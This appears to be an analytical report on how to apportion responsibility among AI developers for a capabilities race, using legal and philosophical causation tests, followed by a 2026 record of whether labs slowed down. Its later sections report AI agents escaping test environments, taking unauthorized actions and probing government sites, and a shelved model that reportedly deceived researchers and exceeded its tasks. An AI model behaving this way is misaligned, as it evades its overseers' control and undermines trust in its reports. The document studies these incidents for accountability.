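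## Dividing responsibility among many developers

An evaluator can show that one company broke its promise, but a race takes several companies, and each can argue that the others would have raced without it. When that argument is correct, as it often is, the usual test of causation, whether the race would have happened without the company, doesn't identify that company as a cause.

### When no single developer makes a difference

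Under the but-for test, an act caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without the act. Suppose five developers are racing and any two would be enough to keep the race going. If developer A drops out, the other four carry on. The same is true of B, C, D and E, so by this test nobody caused the race.

Courts faced this problem long before AI. In one type of case, two people carelessly start separate fires, which join and burn down a house that either fire alone would have destroyed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* explains that English and American judges hold both people liable, although neither fire was necessary to destroy the house. They also impose liability when there are three or more causes and any two would have been enough, as with the five developers.

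The but-for test sometimes still works if the harm is described more exactly. Perhaps the race would have continued without A, but more slowly. If the other four would have reached a dangerous capability in June 2028 without A, and A's presence brings that forward to March, everyone has three fewer months to prepare because of A. This method is limited because, with enough detail, almost anything makes some difference to how an event happens.

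### Harms that developers cause together

Legal theorists address this problem with the NESS test ("necessary element of a sufficient set"). As *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020) sets it out, a condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that was enough to produce the outcome but would not have been enough without it. If A and B both race, that is enough for a race, but without A, B has nobody to race. A is therefore a cause, and the same reasoning applies to the other four.

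A condition counts only if it actually occurred, so a sixth company that considered racing but held back is not a cause. The order of events can matter too. If D's rushed model causes an accident a week before E's would have caused the same one, D caused the accident and E did not, just as a fire that reaches a house after another fire has destroyed it did not burn it down. E may still be a cause of the race, however.

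In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) made a moral argument with a similar structure. He imagined that X and Y shoot him at the same moment and that either shot alone would have killed him. Given that the other person shoots, neither shot makes a difference, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither person acted wrongly. Parfit answered that an act that harms nobody by itself can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people.

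Parfit then had to exclude bystanders from the group responsible for the harm. Fred Astaire did nothing wrong, even though the victim would have lived if X, Y and Astaire had all acted differently. So Parfit counted only the smallest group whose members would have prevented the harm by all acting differently. With five racing developers, any four form such a group, so there are five such groups and each developer belongs to four of them. Parfit saw that cases like this, with no single smallest group, needed a further rule.

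Parfit withdrew the argument four years later. In *What We Together Do* (1988), a rough draft, he wrote that we can judge each person by his own act and by what he had reason to believe. If X and Y each shot the same man without knowing about the other, both attempted murder, and whose bullet killed him doesn't matter morally. If they had agreed to shoot, each did wrong by agreeing, because that made the other more likely to fire. A developer that persuades its rivals they must race is in a similar position, whatever its own models do.

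### How close a choice came to deciding the outcome

The NESS test counts all five developers as causes but does not measure how responsible each one is. *Responsibility and Blame*, by the computer scientists Chockler and Halpern, proposes measuring an actor's degree of responsibility as 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the fewest other changes needed before that actor's choice decides the outcome. An actor that is not a cause scores 0. If a candidate wins an election by 11 votes to 0, five voters would have to switch before any one of the remaining votes decided the result, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6.

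In the five-way race, A's choice decides the outcome only if exactly one other developer is racing. Three of the other four would have to drop out first, so *k* is 3 and A's degree of responsibility is 1/4. If only A and B are racing, either can end the race by stopping, so *k* is 0 and each has a degree of 1.

A's score therefore falls from 1 to 1/4 when three more companies join, even though A has done nothing different. This is reasonable if the score measures how much A could have achieved by stopping. But it would be perverse to use the score to discount blame, because a developer could then reduce its own blame by encouraging others to race.

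Chockler and Halpern use a separate measure, the degree of blame, for actors who don't know their situation. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner without knowing which one of them has live bullets. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. All ten have a degree of blame of 1/10, because that was each one's chance of being the killer.

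Suppose A has to decide at the same time as its rivals, and thinks it equally likely that one of them will race or that four will. Its degree of blame is the average of 1 and 1/4, or 0.625. If all four do race, A can't cite its low score of 1/4 in its defense, because it didn't know that score when it decided. Chockler and Halpern add that what an actor should have known may matter more than what it did know. Their definitions deliberately leave out intentions and alternatives, so 0.625 is not a moral verdict.

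### Dividing the whole among its causes

Splitting a bill for damage requires shares that add up to the whole. The usual method is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the gains from cooperation. Each actor's share is its average marginal contribution, meaning how much the total changes when that actor joins the others.

Suppose a race starts once the leader, A, and at least one of two followers, B and C, have joined. Each developer's Shapley share of the responsibility is the fraction of possible joining orders in which its arrival starts the race. B starts it in the order A, B, C, and C starts it in the order A, C, B. In the other four orders, at least one follower has joined before A, so A starts it. The shares are therefore 4/6, or 2/3, for A and 1/6 each for B and C.

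A could have prevented the race on its own, so its degree of responsibility is 1. B's choice matters only if C drops out, so B's degree is 1/2, and C's is the same.

| Situation | Degree of responsibility | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|
| **Two developers race** | 1 each | 1/2 each |
| **Five race, and any two are enough** | 1/4 each | 1/5 each |
| **A is needed, plus B or C** | A 1, B and C 1/2 each | A 2/3, B and C 1/6 each |

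One actor's Shapley share can grow only if another's shrinks, but several actors can each have a degree of 1. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) notes that the degree allows comparisons between different situations, while a Shapley-type value compares the actors within one. If the three-way race did $6 billion of damage, A's Shapley share would be $4 billion and the others' would be $1 billion each. An observer can use B's degree to find out whether B could have stopped the race.

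*Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) uses the Shapley value to divide a group's blame among its members, and cites a proof that only this method meets three conditions. The shares must add up to the total, actors in the same position must get the same share, and an actor that contributes more to every group in one scenario than in another must get more blame in the first. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that actors that contribute nothing also get no blame. But these are conditions for a fair division, and *Shapley Revisited* (2025), a paper on databases, argues that they don't make the Shapley value the only valid measure of responsibility.

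Shares of responsibility are also a poor guide to what anyone should do. In an example from Parfit, four people can save a hundred trapped miners by standing on a platform. If a fifth person joins them, his equal share of the rescue is 20 lives, but he has added nothing and could have saved ten people elsewhere. A share can instead understate what a developer could have changed. In a two-developer race, each has a Shapley share of one half, but either could have prevented all of the harm.

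All these numbers depend on whom the analyst includes. Suppose a government could have ended the five-way race by passing a law, and did not. Its degree of responsibility is 1, and each developer's is still 1/4. But the government's Shapley share is 2/3, which cuts each developer's from 1/5 to 1/15. If two of the five developers are in China, beyond that government's reach, the government's degree of responsibility falls to 1/2, because one of those two would also have to stop for the race to end.

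An observer dividing responsibility needs a principle for choosing whom to include. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) discusses a hospital with 100 doctors, none of whom treats a certain patient. Any of them could have treated him, but only one was assigned to him. Only that doctor's failure counts as a cause, because doctors normally treat their own patients and not other doctors' patients. By the same reasoning, the division should include a government responsible for protecting the public from the companies on its territory, but not a distant government with no AI industry.

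Nobody knows which combinations of real developers would be enough to sustain a race, so an observer might do better to try several plausible combinations and see whether the ranking of developers holds. *From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) similarly notes that the exact values assigned to causes may mean little even when they rank the causes usefully.

### Causal share and fault

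Two developers with the same causal score can deserve very different judgments. Suppose D and E both have a causal score of 1/4. D knew that its monitors missed half of all sabotage attempts, had enough cash to last for years, broke a written promise to wait and paid lobbyists to defeat a bill on audits. E had no such warning, would have gone bankrupt after a two-month delay, kept its promises and supported the bill, so D deserves most of the blame.

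Some leading developers know about the danger. Hubinger, the head of alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", according to Axios, so Anthropic could hardly claim ignorance. But the standard for responsibility also has to include what a careful developer would have discovered. Otherwise, a company that never looked for the danger would be held less responsible than one that looked and said what it found.

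How much a developer would give up by holding back depends on its alternatives. A developer that says it had to choose between racing and closing may really have been choosing between a launch in May and a launch in June. What a developer does give up is evidence of how seriously it takes its own warnings. Karpf thinks that Amodei's concern is genuine but "takes a back seat to his commercial ambitions", since he was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares. But going ahead with the sale is better evidence of Anthropic's priorities than of harm, because it did not necessarily make any model less safe.

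A developer that breaks a promise is more at fault because others may have relied on it. A rival that delayed its launch after reading the promise is worse off than if nobody had made it.

Lobbying is harder to judge, because a company can support rules that mostly burden others. Fortune (2026) quoted Amodei as saying that Anthropic tries "very hard to make proposals that disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies", but Karpf says Anthropic has asked only for regulation that gives it an advantage over its competitors. An observer could test these claims by comparing each proposed rule with what the company already does. A law requiring audits that Anthropic has already arranged would add little to its burden. The 60- to 90-day waiting period that Amodei proposed would restrict it more, since the company is trying a wait of only 14 days on its own.

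Courts that divide damages can consider both the strength of each party's causal connection and its degree of fault. Amodei wants fault to decide how AI companies share liability, and Mowshowitz quotes him with approval. An observer should still report causal connection and fault separately. A combined score would hide whether a company ranked high because it contributed a lot to the racing or because it behaved badly.

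### When nobody can tell whose product did the harm

Judith Sindell developed cancer because her mother had taken DES, a drug for preventing miscarriage, while pregnant with her. Many companies had made the drug, and she could not find out which one had made her mother's pills. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California let her claim damages from manufacturers according to their shares of the market. A company with 20% of sales would pay $200,000 of a $1 million award, unless it proved it could not have made the pills.

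The company might pay Sindell for an injury it didn't cause. But if 1,000 women had similar claims, its pills probably injured about 200 of them, and paying a fifth of each claim would cost about the same as paying those 200 in full.

Dividing responsibility by market share worked for the pills because they were nearly identical, but AI models are not equally dangerous. Suppose developer A has 80% of customers and a 1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe, while developer B has 20% of customers and a 4% chance. Under this method, A would bear 80% of the responsibility even though B accounts for 80% of the risk.

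Each DES injury was also caused by one manufacturer's drug, but that manufacturer could no longer be identified. In a race, the developers may all be known and may all have contributed to the harm. Market-share liability would fit better if criminals used one of several similar models and left no record of which one.

### Many hands

Responsibility can also be hard to assign inside a company, because everyone who contributed to a launch can blame someone else. Suppose a safety team reports a serious flaw, and a manager summarizes it as a minor one. A lawyer checks that the launch is legal, the chief executive approves it based on the summary, and the board sees only the launch date.

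In a 1980 article about public officials, the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the difficulty of dividing responsibility among many people the problem of many hands. He argued for judging individuals by what they personally did and knew, rather than blaming whoever is at the top or the whole organization. A company could make such judgments easier by having a named manager sign every decision to shorten a test and record the reason.

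Spiekermann (2014), in *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects*, uses Thompson's phrase for harms that millions of people cause together although each person's act has a negligible effect, such as the harms from driving or using plastic bags. Paying for a chatbot is a similarly small contribution. A frontier developer's contribution is not negligible, because it has only a few close competitors and can commit billions of dollars in one decision.

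The political philosopher Iris Marion Young, whose main example was clothing made in sweatshops, argued that people who take part in a harmful system share a responsibility to change it, even if they have broken no rule. She thought that those with more power or more to gain from it should usually do more. She was more concerned with this forward-looking responsibility than with blame, but it doesn't replace blame for people who did wrong.

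In her view, even investors who never approved a rushed launch would have something to do, such as agreeing in advance to accept a delay when a model fails a test. A single subscriber has little influence, but a bank buying AI for 100,000 employees could refuse any model without an independent safety report. Staff at AI companies also have influence because their skills are scarce.

Governments have the most power, and the US government has sometimes used it to discourage restraint. Two days after the leaders of AI companies called for a slowdown, Trump rejected the idea and called its supporters a negative force (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026). Sacks told CBS News that fears about AI were becoming "a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026). A government that discourages companies from slowing down and leaves safety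 entirely to them is partly responsible for the result. The companies are still responsible too, because they were free to be more careful than the government asked.

### "Others would do it anyway"

A developer may argue that the race would have continued without it. If the developer means that the race had other causes, the argument fails under the NESS test, since an act can be a cause without being necessary. If it means that its withdrawal would have made nothing better, that empirical claim may be true. Parfit thought such facts matter to what someone should do. If he could save either one person's life or another's arm, and somebody else would certainly save the life, he thought he should save the arm.

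A developer's claim that a rival would have taken its place works as an excuse only if the rival would have been just as fast and just as dangerous. The rival might have needed six months to catch up, or might have built a safer system. And if each careless system carries its own risk, one more careless developer adds to the danger even when others are racing too.

To support this defense, a company would need evidence, dating from before its decision, that a particular rival had the chips, money and staff to take its place. It would also have to accept that if others would have built the same models anyway, it can't take full credit for the cures those models help to find.

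### "Slowing alone achieves nothing"

A developer may reasonably doubt that anyone would follow its example. Parfit considered cases where people together cause harm that no one of them could reduce by holding back alone. If holding back can't make things worse, he thought each person should hold back if there is any chance that enough others will too. If holding back has a downside, they face a coordination problem, and each needs to estimate what the others will do.

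Suppose a joint slowdown would be worth 100 points, and a developer that slows first loses 5 points whatever happens. If there is a 10% chance that going first causes enough rivals to follow, the expected gain is 10 points, which is more than the loss. At a 4% chance, the expected gain is only 4 points, so slowing first is not justified. The defense therefore depends on how likely rivals are to follow, and a company that relies on it should be able to give an estimate of that chance.

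A developer could also make a conditional promise, an idea Parfit discusses in *Reasons and Persons*. For example, it might announce that it won't start a new frontier training run before 1 June if four named rivals publish the same promise by 1 February. If they refuse, it loses nothing. Antitrust law is a reason to make the offer through a government, but not to avoid making it. A company that says it would slow down if others did, and then rejects such an offer on reasonable terms, undermines its excuse for racing.

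Sacks, who was the White House's AI czar until March 2026, rejects the whole complaint. He told Anthropic and OpenAI that they are the frontier, and that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). He also said they should stop asking for an antitrust waiver "so you can form a cartel" and for an approval process that overrides product liability. He thinks product liability already gives them reason to be careful.

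No law forces an AI developer to launch its next model, but an agreement between rivals to slow down could bring an antitrust case. A developer can slow down alone without that risk, though the others may not follow.

Product liability is also weak against the largest dangers, because a company can lose only what it has, and nobody could sue after a catastrophe that killed everyone. If a company worth $1 trillion takes a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion of damage, the expected damage is $100 billion, but the company's own expected loss is only $10 billion. It would have too little reason to be careful even if courts worked perfectly.

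### "China will not stop"

Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reported that AI executives were arguing they couldn't slow down because they feared China would catch up. The fear has some basis, since Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, ranked above Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in a broad comparison of text models and cost roughly 40% less. Amodei rejects a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

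A strong Chinese model shows that China can follow closely, but not that it would take the lead if American companies slowed down, or that its government is trying to build superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence". If so, an American effort to beat China could provoke China to start racing. The paper also points out that at most one country can win, that it might not be the United States, and that people could lose control of the winner's system.

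Developers with a larger lead can slow down more without losing it. Suppose American developers are eight months ahead and work at half speed for six months, while Chinese developers continue at full speed. The Americans make three months of progress and the Chinese make six, so the lead shrinks to five months. It would shrink less if the Chinese developers had been copying American models, since they would have less to copy. Mowshowitz reads Amodei as accepting that America's advantage allows reasonable precautions, and agrees.

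A company using this defense should therefore say how large it thinks the lead is, how much of it a particular precaution would use up, and what evidence it has about Chinese plans. The defense also covers only haste that China caused. It can't excuse a developer in San Francisco for dropping two weeks of tests to launch before a rival in the same city. Internal messages may show which rival the managers had in mind.

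### Leading in order to raise standards

Amodei's defense of Anthropic is different, because he presents its success as part of the remedy. In his account of the "race to the top", a careful company shows that responsible practices are possible and uses market pressure to spread them. For example, he says that when someone joins Anthropic because of one of its practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few people do so, he writes, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice.

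This is plausible, and OpenAI's promise to follow Anthropic in admitting outside evaluators may be an example. But applicants have a reason to tell Anthropic what they think it wants to hear, so Mowshowitz worries that rivals may get a false impression of what matters to applicants. The argument also doesn't require Anthropic to be in the lead, since Amodei concedes in a footnote that the method works to some extent, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't.

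Whether the strategy reduces risk depends on how its two effects compare. Suppose three developers each carry an independent 5% risk of causing a catastrophe, for a total risk of 14.3%. A more careful company joins them with a risk of 2%, and its example lowers each of the others' risks to 4%. The total falls to 13.3%. But if its lead also makes the others hurry, so that their risks return to 5%, the total rises to 16%.

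The evidence for this defense would be a list of practices that rivals adopted after Anthropic did, with dates and some reason to think they wouldn't have adopted them anyway. An observer would have to weigh these against the occasions when rivals sped up because of Anthropic. A company can collect the first kind of evidence from its own recruits, but the second is mostly in its rivals' files. Anthropic's competitor clause also counts against the defense, because a company that lowers its standards when it loses its lead is following its rivals instead of raising their standards.

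### Staff who stay and staff who leave

Jacob Coxon did not accept the defense. When he resigned from Anthropic, he wrote that the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", and Axios reported that he left so as not to contribute to the race. Hubinger agreed with him about the danger but stayed, and said he believed Anthropic was "trying its best". Both can be acting reasonably if they disagree about what effect their own work has.

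Coxon makes the same charge against both companies, but the evidence may be stronger against one than the other. His resignation shows that he was sincere, but it doesn't establish that the charge is correct. To find either company at fault, an observer would need to know what its managers knew, which precautions they rejected and why. Coxon is a useful witness on those points because he spent years at both companies.

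Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, extended the argument to other employees in an October essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. The usual objection is that less careful people would replace them. This applies "others would do it anyway" to a single job, and it needs the same kind of evidence, such as how long the company takes to replace a safety researcher and whether the replacement is as willing to object.

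The effect of leaving also depends on how many people leave. If five people leave a safety team of 100, the company may launch on schedule with fewer people checking the model. If 60 leave together, it may have to postpone the launch. Parfit analyzed cases like this, where the outcome is best if everyone changes course but gets worse if only one person does. An employee who thinks the team is in this position could sign a pledge to resign that takes effect only when enough colleagues have signed it.

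## Did AI developers slow down after September 2026?

OpenAI slowed down for weeks at a time. In the second half of 2026, it twice paused some of its most advanced training, and it cancelled a model it had planned to launch in October. Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) kept launching or promising stronger models. No public evidence shows a lasting slowdown at any of the four companies after the September calls for restraint.

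On 12 September, leading figures at all four companies supported a slower pace. The record has to begin in July because recognizing a change in a company's behavior requires knowing what it was doing before.

| Developer and date | Event | Departure from earlier schedule | Follows a rival's move | Cause that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI, late July** | Pauses some training for two weeks | Yes | No sign | Security failure |
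| **OpenAI, 7 August** | Slows work on its Astra model | Yes | No sign | Its own test results |
| **OpenAI, 28 August** | Restarts its largest training run | Returns to plan, late | No sign | New safeguards |
| **OpenAI, early September** | Launches GPT-6 Astra | Late, by an unknown amount | Unknown | Safeguards judged sufficient |
| **OpenAI, 25 September** | Pauses training again | Yes | No sign | Second security failure |
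| **OpenAI, 28 September** | Shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Yes, from October | No sign | Failed safety tests |
| **Google, 13 October** | Publishes safety report on Gemini 4 Argon | Unknown | Unknown | Ordinary progress |
| **Anthropic, 9 November** | Launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | No sign | Unknown | Ordinary progress |
| **SpaceXAI, 10 November** | Musk predicts that Grok 5 will pass a Claude model | Unknown | Yes, a rival sets the target | Catching up |
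| **OpenAI, November** | Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Unknown | Unknown | Ordinary progress |
| **Anthropic, 30 November** | Promises to delay its next pretraining run | Yes, if it keeps the promise | No sign | Alignment and security work |
| **Anthropic, 4 December** | Publishes its pretraining loss | Yes, labs rarely do this | Yes, OpenAI's disclosure | Reaction to OpenAI |

OpenAI has the most entries partly because it disclosed the most accidents. A company that never announces a pause may have had no accidents, or may not have disclosed them, so the number of pauses is a poor measure of how careful each company is.

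### Pauses after accidents

OpenAI paused training twice after its AI agents got out of their test environments and took unauthorized actions online. The first pause began in late July. OpenAI explained in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). If that hold also began in late July, it lasted about a month.

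The second incident happened on 20 September, and OpenAI announced another pause five days later. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reported that the company would resume after confirming that the gap in its controls was closed and testing the system further. OpenAI set no date. In Condon (2026), *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company expected to "hit pause" again as AI develops.

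Pauses after such visible failures are weak evidence that OpenAI would stop for a danger that had not yet caused an incident. Stopping in that case would be harder to explain to customers and investors.

The accident explains the second pause better than a shortage of chips does, because the pause came within days of it and OpenAI tied the end of the pause to a security fix. A shortage could also have contributed, since pausing training can free chips for customers. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported on 11 September that heavy use of Astra had led OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. Pressure from the White House is a poor explanation, since Trump told reporters that week that the country would not be "putting on brakes".

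OpenAI's caution began before Amodei's September essay. The first pause came about seven weeks earlier. The day before the essay appeared, Siddiqui reported that Altman had told staff OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals.

The pauses may have slowed OpenAI less than it might seem. If the second pause also lasted two weeks, the two covered about a fifth of the roughly 19 weeks between late July and early December, and the first stopped only part of the company's training. A developer working twice as fast as it did a year earlier could stop all work for a fifth of the time and still progress 1.6 times as fast as it did then. It could also catch up afterward using methods its researchers found during the pause.

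OpenAI's new monitoring could slow the company for longer, because it uses computing power for as long as it continues. OpenAI estimated that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. With a fixed number of chips, 120 units of computing power would then support 100 units of monitored work, a loss of about a sixth.

### Waiting for safety tests

OpenAI showed a different kind of restraint with Astra in August, because it acted on a test result. On the night of 6 August it concluded that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that OpenAI would slow work on Astra until it had the right safeguards, as its own safety framework required.

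By 1 September, OpenAI had decided that Astra reached the critical level and that its safeguards were good enough for release. In one set of tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI launched Astra within five weeks of the first warning. Outsiders can't tell how much of that time was delay, because they don't know the original launch date. OpenAI judged for itself whether it had met its framework's conditions.

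The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is easier to assess because OpenAI's earlier plan to launch it in October became public. The company confirmed on 28 September that it would not do so, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that the model had tried to deceive researchers and had gone beyond its assigned tasks.

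This decision probably cost OpenAI revenue, because people expected GPT-6.1 Astra to be much better at working without human help, which customers pay for. But OpenAI had announced its second pause only three days earlier, and it would have struggled to defend releasing a model that it knew exceeded its instructions.

OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November and reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) that the model took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. If GPT-6.2 is a repaired version of GPT-6.1, canceling GPT-6.1 delayed OpenAI by about a month. If OpenAI had always planned to launch both, it lost a whole release.

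The interval between OpenAI's major launches hardly changed. GPT-6 Astra came a little over two months after the limited launch of GPT-5.6 in late June, and GPT-6.2 followed about two months later. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* said that stricter requirements were slowing the company's releases. That may well be true, since OpenAI would apparently have launched a new Astra model in October without them.

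OpenAI and Anthropic deserve no credit for restraint under government restrictions, because they did not choose it. Under the June limits on GPT-5.6, officials approved access customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*). The government suspended Anthropic's models the same month.

### Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI

Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, eight weeks after Amodei wrote that the pace must slow. The two are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and only approved organizations can use Mythos, which lacks them. The model set new highs on several outside benchmarks and cost 20% less than its predecessor, according to *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026). It also produced text up to 30% faster, according to *Introducing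 Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026).

Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches New Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 Models* (2026) quoted TechCrunch's observation that the launch was Anthropic's first release since METR's assessment of its research speed. METR had published that assessment four days earlier, so the launch can't show how Anthropic responded to it.

Anthropic's release schedule shows no sign of a slowdown. The company released two updates between Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.2 in November, or one about every two and a half months. Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 were about the same distance apart the previous winter. Progress on its internal models didn't obviously slow either. Their top score on the company's index rose 10.5 points between August and November, while METR's estimate of the usual pace implies a gain of fewer than 10 points even over four months. Two scores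 are too few to show that Anthropic sped up, but they don't suggest that it slowed down.

The six-week delay that Amodei announced on 30 November could be a real change, but it came too late to affect this record.

Google gave even less information about its plans. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Argon model scored above the steady trend of the company's own capability index, which Google attributed to more computing power and organizational investment. This is evidence against a slowdown before October, but only weak evidence about what Google did afterward, because it must have finished most of the work on Argon before September.

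OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 should have reduced the pressure on its rivals that October. As with the June suspension of Anthropic's models, a racing competitor could have responded by testing more or by hurrying. Google published Argon's safety report 15 days after the decision, and Anthropic launched Fable 5.2 six weeks after it. Neither company has published the dates it had planned, so outsiders can't tell whether either changed its plans.

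Musk was more open about wanting to catch up. On 10 November he said that Grok 4.8, which SpaceXAI had not yet released, was "not as good" as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and predicted that Grok 5 would pass it within two or three months (International Business Times UK, *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival*, 2026). Two months earlier he had endorsed Amodei's call, which is compatible with these remarks if he thinks only the leaders should slow down. The remarks show that SpaceXAI was treating a rival's model as its target, but not that pacing has failed, because in one of Fudenberg and Koh's models a follower goes at full speed even while the leader waits for safety research.

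Spending plans also suggest that AI developers did not slow down. As of October, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend as much as $740 billion in 2026, up from about $410 billion in 2025, according to figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). But spending does not closely track the pace of research, and a lab could slow down for months without changing these totals.

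### Why executives talked about pacing

The gap between the September calls and what companies did afterward led some commentators to look for other motives. In *Frontier Overhangs*, Thompson (2026) believes that safety concerns motivate the talk of pacing, but argues that a slower pace would also help AI companies with several business problems. He calls these problems overhangs because they have built up as models improved quickly.

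One of them concerns the software that lets a model work as an agent. Thompson had expected Anthropic and OpenAI to profit from closely integrating this software with their own models. Microsoft has since built a version that can switch between models from several companies, which makes each model easier to replace. A company in Anthropic's position might welcome time to improve its products before the next model arrives.

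Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, put more weight on money, suggesting that a multibillion-dollar race for the most capable models "may not be the best sales pitch". Customers' behavior gives this some support. Fortune (2026) reported figures from Ramp, a corporate spending company, showing that the price American businesses paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March to 68 cents by September. At the lower price, sellers need to sell about 70% more tokens to earn the same revenue. Frontier models' share of use also fell, from about 53% in early August to 45% by September.

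Anthropic's most capable public model, Fable 5, had similar trouble. Two months after launch, it accounted for 11% of what companies spent with Anthropic, but its share had stopped growing, according to an August article in Fortune (2026). If customers are content with cheaper models, a developer loses less by delaying its next expensive one.

A third possibility is that the companies were only taking a short break. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) compared the situation in August to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. He listed the cynical explanations, that the labs wanted to keep out newcomers or cut spending before selling shares, or that they had run out of computing power. But he also thought they might be afraid of what their newest models could do.

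The public statements can't show which explanation is right, because an executive could have called for a slowdown either out of fear or to lower costs. According to Axios, Altman said the July incident was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". He may have meant it, but he would have had reason to say it even if he didn't.

The companies' conduct is more informative. A company that mainly wanted to save money would have had little reason to use computing power for monitoring, or to shelve a finished model it could have sold. OpenAI did both, which is evidence that its concern was sincere, at least about its own systems. Anthropic's price cut fits the commercial explanation, but ordinary progress also makes models cheaper. The commercial explanation also better explains why companies kept launching products while asking for a slower pace, although a sincere company that feared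 its rivals might have done the same.

A short break fits the dates best. Nine days after Siegler's article, OpenAI restarted its largest training run, and it launched Astra soon afterward. It paused again in September and launched another Astra model in November. OpenAI itself expected further pauses, which suggests a pattern of stopping for particular failures and then resuming. That is much less than an industry-wide slowdown. Sincere concern could produce this pattern as easily as commercial pressure could.

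### Findings

The same standards apply to every developer in the table below. A developer slowed down if it chose to do work or launch a model later than it had planned. A reaction counts whether the developer sped up or slowed down, and a broken promise counts only if the commitment was clear enough to test. The confidence levels are judgments of how likely each finding is to hold up under a full review of the company's records.

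| Developer | Question | Finding | Confidence | Missing fact that could change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI** | Did it slow down? | Yes, temporarily | High | Whether its planned dates had already slipped for other reasons |
| | Did it react? | Probably, in accepting outside evaluators | Moderate | Whether it had planned this before Anthropic's announcement |
| | Did it break a promise? | Probably not | Low | Full test results for the models in the July incident |
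| **Anthropic** | Did it slow down? | Probably not before December | Moderate | The planned launch date of Fable 5.2 |
| | Did it react? | Yes, in publishing its loss | High | An earlier decision to publish |
| | Did it break a promise? | Probably not | Moderate | What its embedded evaluators can actually see |
| **Google** | Did it slow down? | Probably not | Low | Its launch and testing plans since September |
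| | Did it react? | Unclear | Low | Any change of plan after OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 |
| | Did it break a promise? | Probably not | Low | Whether it has followed its own safety framework |
| **SpaceXAI** | Did it slow down? | Probably not | Low | Grok 5's earlier schedule |
| | Did it react? | Probably, in choosing its target | Moderate | Whether the target changed its spending or testing |
| | Did it break a promise? | Probably not | Low | Whether it has followed its own safety policy |

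OpenAI slowed down temporarily, but its models may not have improved more slowly over the whole period. To find out, an observer would need to know how long the second pause lasted and how OpenAI's best internal models scored each month. The acceleration in its pretraining loss over the past year is some reason to doubt that its models improved more slowly overall.

Anthropic's reaction to OpenAI is unusually well documented, because Kaplan wrote that he was "responding in kind" when he published the company's loss curve. But that reaction was about being open, and it does not show whether Anthropic chose the date or the testing time for Fable 5.2 because of a rival.

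The hardest question about promises is whether OpenAI's models in the July incident had reached the critical level, which would have obliged the company to pause development. Some experts thought they might have. On 1 September OpenAI said that Astra, which was not involved in the incident, was the first model it had placed at that level, so by its own account the July models fell short. Outsiders would need the test results to check this, and would then have to decide whether OpenAI's two-week pause in part of its training was enough.

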